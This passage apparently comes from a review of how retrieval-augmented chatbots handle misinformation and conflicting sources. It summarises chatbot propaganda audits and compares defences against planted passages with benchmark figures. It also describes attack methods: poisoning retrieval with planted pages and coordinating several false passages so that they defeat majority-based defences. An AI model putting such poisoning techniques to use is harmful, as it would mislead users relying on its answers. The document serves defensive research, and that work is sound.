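Laboratory attacks show what a planted passage can do under known conditions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, has looked for the effects of planted falsehoods in public chatbots. *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (Sankaran, 2024) describes NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, which covered 19 false stories from a network of sites posing as American local newspapers. NewsGuard put nearly 600 prompts to ten chatbots, which repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their responses. The prompts were of three types: neutral questions about a story, questions worded as if the story were true, and open requests for help producing disinformation.

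Those three types test different things. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed to refuse, but it may not have adopted the claim, so a single percentage for all three doesn't measure how often chatbots adopt false claims.

NewsGuard's better-known audit, from March 2025, was about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. According to Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume sunt infectate*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. Of the 450 responses, 33 per cent repeated the claims, and 56 linked directly to Pravda articles containing falsehoods.

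NewsGuard concluded that the network was distorting how language models process and present news by flooding search results and web crawlers. The 56 links are good evidence that its pages reached some chatbots through retrieval, but they cannot account for most of the failures. About 150 responses, a third of the 450, repeated a falsehood, and at least 90 of those had no direct link to the network. The chatbots could have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted the premise of a question. Some of the responses with links may also have cited a page to reject its claims.

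NewsGuard took part in a more recent test with the American broadcaster NPR, in which the chatbots did better. The test used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026 (NPR, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). It covered six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled the monastery, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

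On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The other responses did not necessarily endorse the stories, but they fell short of correcting them. The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse. Google's corrected most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came between the two.

The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search results, but the standards differed. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page offered false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if few users would have opened it. This difference makes the chatbots' better result more impressive.

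Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had provided useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Readers would need to see the responses to judge whether they should count as corrections or failures. Google is right that the problem is rare in normal use. If one question in 1,000 (an invented figure) concerned a planted story and a chatbot repeated a quarter of such stories, only one answer in 4,000 would be affected. But a rare failure can still matter to people who ask about a war while it is going on.

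Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his own audits of similar claims found a similar range of failure rates. This makes it less likely that NewsGuard's results are due only to its choice of stories.

An audit of this kind can show that a particular product repeats a particular falsehood, and it can compare products that received the same questions. Small differences between products mean little, because the margin of error is about 15 percentage points for a chatbot that debunks three-quarters of 30 stories. The fall from 33 per cent in 2025 doesn't show that chatbots have improved, because the stories, questions and scoring changed. Results also go out of date quickly. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed on, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That change fixed the failures on those questions but doesn't show whether Bing would handle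 new ones better.

All 30 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have received a perfect score. MisBench's detection test has the same weakness. The auditors could have included equally unlikely-sounding stories about real attacks and petitions, and counted how often the chatbots denied them.

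## How well defences work against each kind of conflict

Suppose someone asks "Who heads company X?" The correct answer is B, and the search program returns these five passages.

| Date | Where the passage comes from | Head of company X |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | trade magazine | A |
| June 2021 | business newspaper | A |
| January 2026 | company X's own website | B |
| April 2026 | local newspaper, about another company called X | D |
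| September 2026 | unknown website, planted by an attacker | C |

A majority vote returns A, which appears in two passages while the other answers appear in one each. A rule that prefers the newest passage returns C, the planted answer. To reach B, a system has to discard the passage about the other company and the one from the unknown website, then take the newest of the remaining three. Skipping the source check leaves C as the newest answer, skipping the company check leaves D, and ignoring the dates gives A a two-to-one majority over B.

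Even the three checks together can fail. If C had replaced B in September and a small website had reported it first, the source check would have rejected a correct update.

### Dates

Some systems apply a newest-first rule. The system in *post-graph-rag* (2026) extracts relations between people and organisations from documents. A developer lists relations that exclude each other, which might include "heads" and "has left", and the system keeps the claim from the later document. The developer also supplies the order of the documents, because texts rarely give the period when a fact was true. A false page reporting that B has left company X would displace the correct fact if it came last in that order.

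*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that search workplace records, includes questions on which such a rule fails. In one, a deadline moves from 1 September to 2 September, and the question asks for the deadline before the change. In another, a revised memo corrects a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23. The question asks for the value in the new row, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the evaluation, gave the corrected interview count, 34.

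A more careful approach stores the period for which each fact holds. *NuggetIndex* (2026) splits documents into single facts and gives each one start and end dates and a status. On questions about facts that change over time, 93.1 per cent of the facts it retrieved were valid at the time in question, 9.1 percentage points more than with ordinary passage retrieval. It also found just as many of the relevant facts. The share of answers containing inconsistent facts fell by 55 per cent, to 7.2 per cent. When two updates conflict, the system can mark the fact as disputed. For company X, it might then report that sources disagree about B and C, which is better than choosing C.

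Defences that rely on dates must choose which date to use, because a document can have several. *TimelyRAG* (2026) uses the time a passage is about, and uses the time the document became available only when the passage's own time is missing or unclear. *Q-TIE* (2026) tests a cruder substitute for a missing date, treating the earliest and latest dates mentioned in the text as the document's period. In one comparison, its method still ranked a relevant passage first for 80 per cent of questions. Neither technique helps against an attacker, who can write any date into a page.

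Giving a model the dates and leaving it to work out the rest is less reliable. Oh and colleagues, who found that swapping two collection dates could change a model's answer, tried several ways of explaining the dates to five open models. Telling the models that the passages were archived versions of one page still left losses of 42 to 58 percentage points. The same labels raised accuracy on questions about the earlier date by 14 to 25 points when each version's collection date matched the date for which it was correct.

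The practical remedy is to leave irrelevant dates out of the prompt and use ordinary software to choose the version that was current on the date in question. When the records were invented and had no collection dates, the five models answered 97 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly. The swaps affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 far less, so newer models may need this remedy less.

### Names and sources

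Checking dates doesn't remove the passage about the other company named X. A system could ask the user which company they mean, but the reply wouldn't settle the choice between A, B and C. The larger models in ConflictBank could use a description when the question included one. The experimenters supplied that description, so the result doesn't show whether a model would ask at the right moment or how often users would find the question a nuisance.

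The alternative is to give an answer for every person or thing that shares the name. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed the debating system MADAM-RAG to do this. After several rounds of debate, it collects one answer for each person or thing and drops the claims that look false. On their mixed dataset, RAMDocs, the best existing method got at most 32.6 per cent of answers exactly right. The team reports that MADAM-RAG improves on this but leaves a substantial gap, especially when some answers have much more support than others, as with Company X, where A has twice as many passages as B.

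Source labels are the obvious defence against planted misinformation, but Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a less credible source's text could outweigh the labels. Filtering by publisher before the model reads anything would avoid this weakness, but it would require a list of trusted publishers and would discard accurate reports from everyone else.

### Comparing a passage with outside evidence

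In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, the MisBench team also proposes a defence, Reconstruct to Discriminate. It has four steps:

1. Identify the main subject of the retrieved passage.
2. Fetch a description of that subject from Wikipedia.
3. Have the model write its own passage about the subject, using the description.
4. Have the model compare the two passages and decide which is more likely to be misinformation.

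The table gives the percentage of conflicting passages that each model flagged, before and after, for questions about a single fact.

| Model | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.2 → 70.7 | 34.9 → 85.8 | 11.8 → 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.4 → 41.3 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 11.2 → 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6 → 71.2 | 99.3 → 95.7 | 63.7 → 86.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.7 → 82.7 | 66.8 → 95.8 | 25.6 → 88.7 |
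| Gemma 2 9B | 53.6 → 67.2 | 94.6 → 92.6 | 43.4 → 71.0 |

The team reports overall gains of 6.0 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B and 20.6 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, which appear to be relative increases. Average detection across questions about one fact and questions that chain two facts rose by about 4.5 percentage points for Qwen (from 78.0 to 82.5 per cent) and 13.2 points for Gemma (from 64.3 to 77.6 per cent).

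Detection improved most for semantic passages in all five models. A description of the real Sebastian Deterding makes it easier to see that a passage concerns someone else. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding only the description to the prompt raised semantic detection from 11 to 42 per cent. Temporal detection fell slightly in three models. Two of them had already detected nearly all the future dates, and a second passage may have drawn attention away from the date.

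The team reports no false-alarm rate for this method, as with MisBench's original detection test. That is a serious gap here, because the last step is to choose which of two texts is more likely to be misinformation, and one of them is the model's own. To measure the rate, the team would need to run the method on true passages too, including recent ones with news that Wikipedia doesn't yet have. In the company example, the method should help against C if Wikipedia names B, but it would count against B if Wikipedia still names A.

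### Comparing claims step by step

*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to resolve conflicts without outside evidence. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, sets out the reasoning behind its own answer and behind the passage's, and checks whether particular statements conflict. If a comparison is too complicated, the model splits it into smaller ones. It continues until it has resolved the conflict or run out of turns.

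The test used 3,000 ConflictBank questions, and only the original answer counted as correct. The middle column shows results for the strongest rival method, in which the model writes down relevant information from its training and then answers.

| Model | Direct answer | Knowledge written first | Micro-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 17.5% | 26.9% |
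| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.1% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 6.8% | 18.3% |

Micro-Act improved every model, but even the best one still got nearly three in four questions wrong. If the questions kept ConflictBank's four options, a model guessing at random would have scored 25 per cent.

Huo and colleagues claim that Micro-Act's advantage over other methods is largest on temporal and semantic conflicts. Its accuracy was similar on all three kinds of conflict, at 26.1 per cent for misinformation, 27.9 for temporal conflicts and 24.9 for semantic ones, so a larger advantage on the last two must come mostly from other methods doing worse on them. Removing the step that splits comparisons reduced Micro-Act's accuracy the most, to 4.2, 4.5 and 0.8 per cent respectively.

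The Micro-Act paper attributes the failures of competing methods to "over-rationalization", meaning that a model treats contradictory claims as compatible. It reports this more often in temporal and semantic conflicts and counts it as an error. But in those conflicts the claims often are compatible. One of the paper's examples asks what position Paul Eugène Gillon "currently or formerly" holds. The model's stored knowledge describes a French politician, while the retrieved passage suggests a Norwegian one. Micro-Act chooses the French politician because most of the evidence places Gillon in France and because an appointment dating from 2010 would be unusually long. Neither reason shows that the passage is false. Two politicians could share the name, and the question covers former positions, so a post held in 2010 would count. An answer that mentioned both men would have been more useful,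 but it would have been marked wrong.

The same scoring affects the team's analysis of Micro-Act's mistakes. In 63 per cent of them, the model said it didn't know or couldn't tell, which is better than accepting a false claim. In the other 37 per cent, it relied too heavily on the retrieved text.

### Changing the model's activations

Yang and colleagues leave the prompt alone and alter the hidden states, to correct the preference for the first passage that they had found. They set aside a fifth of their data and used it to calculate a correction for each layer, where m is the average state from the passages read separately and c is the state from all of them together:

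u = (m − c) ÷ length of (m − c)

The correction, u, is a vector of length 1 that points from the biased reading towards the balanced one. The researchers added u to the model's hidden states while it answered new questions, either for only the first word of the answer or for every word.

| Model and conflict | Unsteered | First word | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation (accuracy) | 27.5% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
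| Llama 3.1 8B, temporal (accuracy) | 19.5% | 25.7% | 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, misinformation (accuracy) | 51.8% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, temporal (accuracy) | 63.2% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shared names (imbalance, lower is better) | 41.5 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, shared names (imbalance, lower is better) | 39.8 | 28.4 | 28.8 |

Steering nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts, but it remained well below the 49.7 per cent that Llama 3.1 70B achieved without steering. gpt-oss-20b, which had much less room to improve, gained 0.9 points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 800 test questions. Steering only the first word lowered its accuracy. A different correction that strengthens the model's reliance on the whole prompt worked slightly better than steering for gpt-oss-20b, at 65.5 per cent.

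Steering can help a model that overlooks the passage it needs, but it doesn't identify which passage is true. Even if the model gave equal weight to all five passages about company X, A would still have more support than B. Steering also requires access to the model's internal states, so users of closed commercial models can't apply it.

### Trusting what most passages support

Other defences rely on agreement among the passages. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one passage can't influence how the model reads another. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other.

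Both come with a mathematical guarantee, which a simple vote can illustrate. Suppose a system retrieves five passages, an attacker controls one, and three others support the right answer. Even if the fifth agrees with the attacker, the right answer wins by three votes to two, whatever the attacker writes. The guarantee holds only if the number of planted passages is limited and enough honest passages agree on the right answer. The Company X example meets the first condition but not the second, because only one honest passage names B.

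*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among passages in a model's hidden states. A separate small model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the method records how each passage shifts the hidden state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and then finds a central point that a minority of unusual passages can't move far. It keeps up to half of the retrieved passages in the prompt, choosing those close to that point and to their neighbours.

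They prove that the passages kept will include no planted ones if three assumptions hold by a sufficient margin:

- Planted passages make up less than half of those retrieved.
- The honest passages shift the hidden state in similar directions.
- Every planted passage shifts it in a clearly different direction from the honest ones.

The defence depends heavily on the last assumption, and the team acknowledges that not every false passage will satisfy it. Outdated pages can undermine the second assumption. The genuine passages about company X name three different people, so the one naming B could look like the outlier. Even when the prompt contains no planted text, the model can still answer A.

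The tests used ten passages per question, one of them planted. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B under the PoisonedRAG attack, averaged over three question collections.

| Defence | Right, no attack | Right, under attack | Planted answer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 71% | 12% |
| AstuteRAG | 79% | 74% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 80% | 79% | 12% |
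| RAGSentinel | 68% | 66% | 5% |

RAGSentinel was best at keeping out the planted answer, but TrustRAG, which filters groups of passages and also draws on the model's own knowledge, gave more correct answers both with and without an attack. Quan and colleagues emphasise that RAGSentinel did not lower accuracy with Mistral 7B on one collection, but with Llama it lowered accuracy by 7, 15 and 14 points.

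The protection weakened as the number of planted passages grew, as the theory predicts. When about four of the ten passages were planted, Mistral 7B began to give the planted answer more often than the right one. With five planted, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 31 per cent.

### When the attacker supplies the agreement

Li, Guo and Xu (2027) argue in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* that a coordinated attacker manufactures agreement between passages. For each question, they wrote three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. At least one of the three was among the five retrieved passages for 94 per cent of questions, and all three were for 53 per cent.

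Li and colleagues' versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG made identical choices because the answers were so short. The attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time when one planted passage reached the prompt, 52 per cent with two and 59 per cent with three. In a separate test without any defence, the figures were 48, 54 and 58 per cent. Relying on agreement therefore gave good protection against one planted passage and almost none against two or three. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the defences' mathematical guarantees, which never covered such cases.

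Their own defence, CoordGuard, reverses the rule by removing a group of passages that closely resemble both each other and the question. With Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, this cut the attack's success rate from 58 to 17 per cent. But accuracy without an attack fell from 33 to 19 per cent, because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. In 80 per cent of the unattacked questions where CoordGuard made the answer worse, it had removed the only passages supporting the right answer.

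CoordGuard also has a milder setting that acts only on unusually suspicious groups. It kept accuracy at 32 per cent, while the attack succeeded 33 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, the stricter setting lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

Removing the planted passages often didn't restore the right answer. With the stricter setting, the model gave the right answer to 21 per cent of the questions where the attack had worked, and a different wrong answer to 61 per cent. Replacing the removed passages with further search results that contained no planted text raised the share of right answers to 40 per cent.

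RAGSentinel keeps the passages that fit the majority, and CoordGuard removes the group that fits together best. The right approach depends on how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls, which is information the system doesn't have. Both teams tested their defences only on false passages. With outdated pages, neither keeping nor removing the passages that agree is reliable, because many pages may state a fact that held for ten years and only one may state the fact that replaced it.

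### What defences cost

A defence runs on every question, and most questions involve no attack. In the Llama results above, RAGSentinel lost 12 points of accuracy without an attack and gained 13 under attack, so it would raise overall accuracy only if nearly half of all questions were under attack. An operator might still accept lower overall accuracy if a planted answer, about a medicine for example, would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. TrustRAG's average shows no such loss without an attack. In a test with GPT-4o mini, Micro-Act lost less than 2 points on questions without a conflict.

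These defences also require extra computation. On Natural Questions, an undefended system took 0.49 seconds per question, RAGSentinel about 1 second and RobustRAG about 3. With GPT-4o, Micro-Act cost 2 cents per question, against 1.2 cents for the strongest competing method and 0.6 cents for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Huo and colleagues call this modest, and for most uses it is, though a service answering a million questions a day would pay $14,000 a day more than with ordinary reasoning.

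It is harder to find out how many correct updates a defence rejects. In the Micro-Act tests, every passage that conflicted with the model's knowledge was wrong, so a method that always trusted the model's memory would have scored very well, even though it would have removed the main reason for using retrieval. If true updates are more common than falsehoods, as outdated sources were in Cattan and colleagues' Google results, a defence that resists both equally will do more harm than good. A fair test would pair each false passage with one in the same style that describes a real change, and report how many of each the system accepted.

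### Matching the check to the conflict

| Conflict | Useful signal | Suitable check | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | who published the claim, and whether independent sources support it | compare the claim with trusted evidence from outside the retrieved passages | it rejects true news that trusted sources don't have yet, and copies of one falsehood can pass for independent support |
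| Temporal | the period for which the claim holds | match that period to the date in the question | the page gives no period, the model uses an irrelevant date, or a planted page poses as the latest news |
| Semantic | the description that goes with the name | match the description to the question, or ask the user which one they mean | the question contains no description, the lookup finds the wrong bearer of the name, or the system labels a true passage false |
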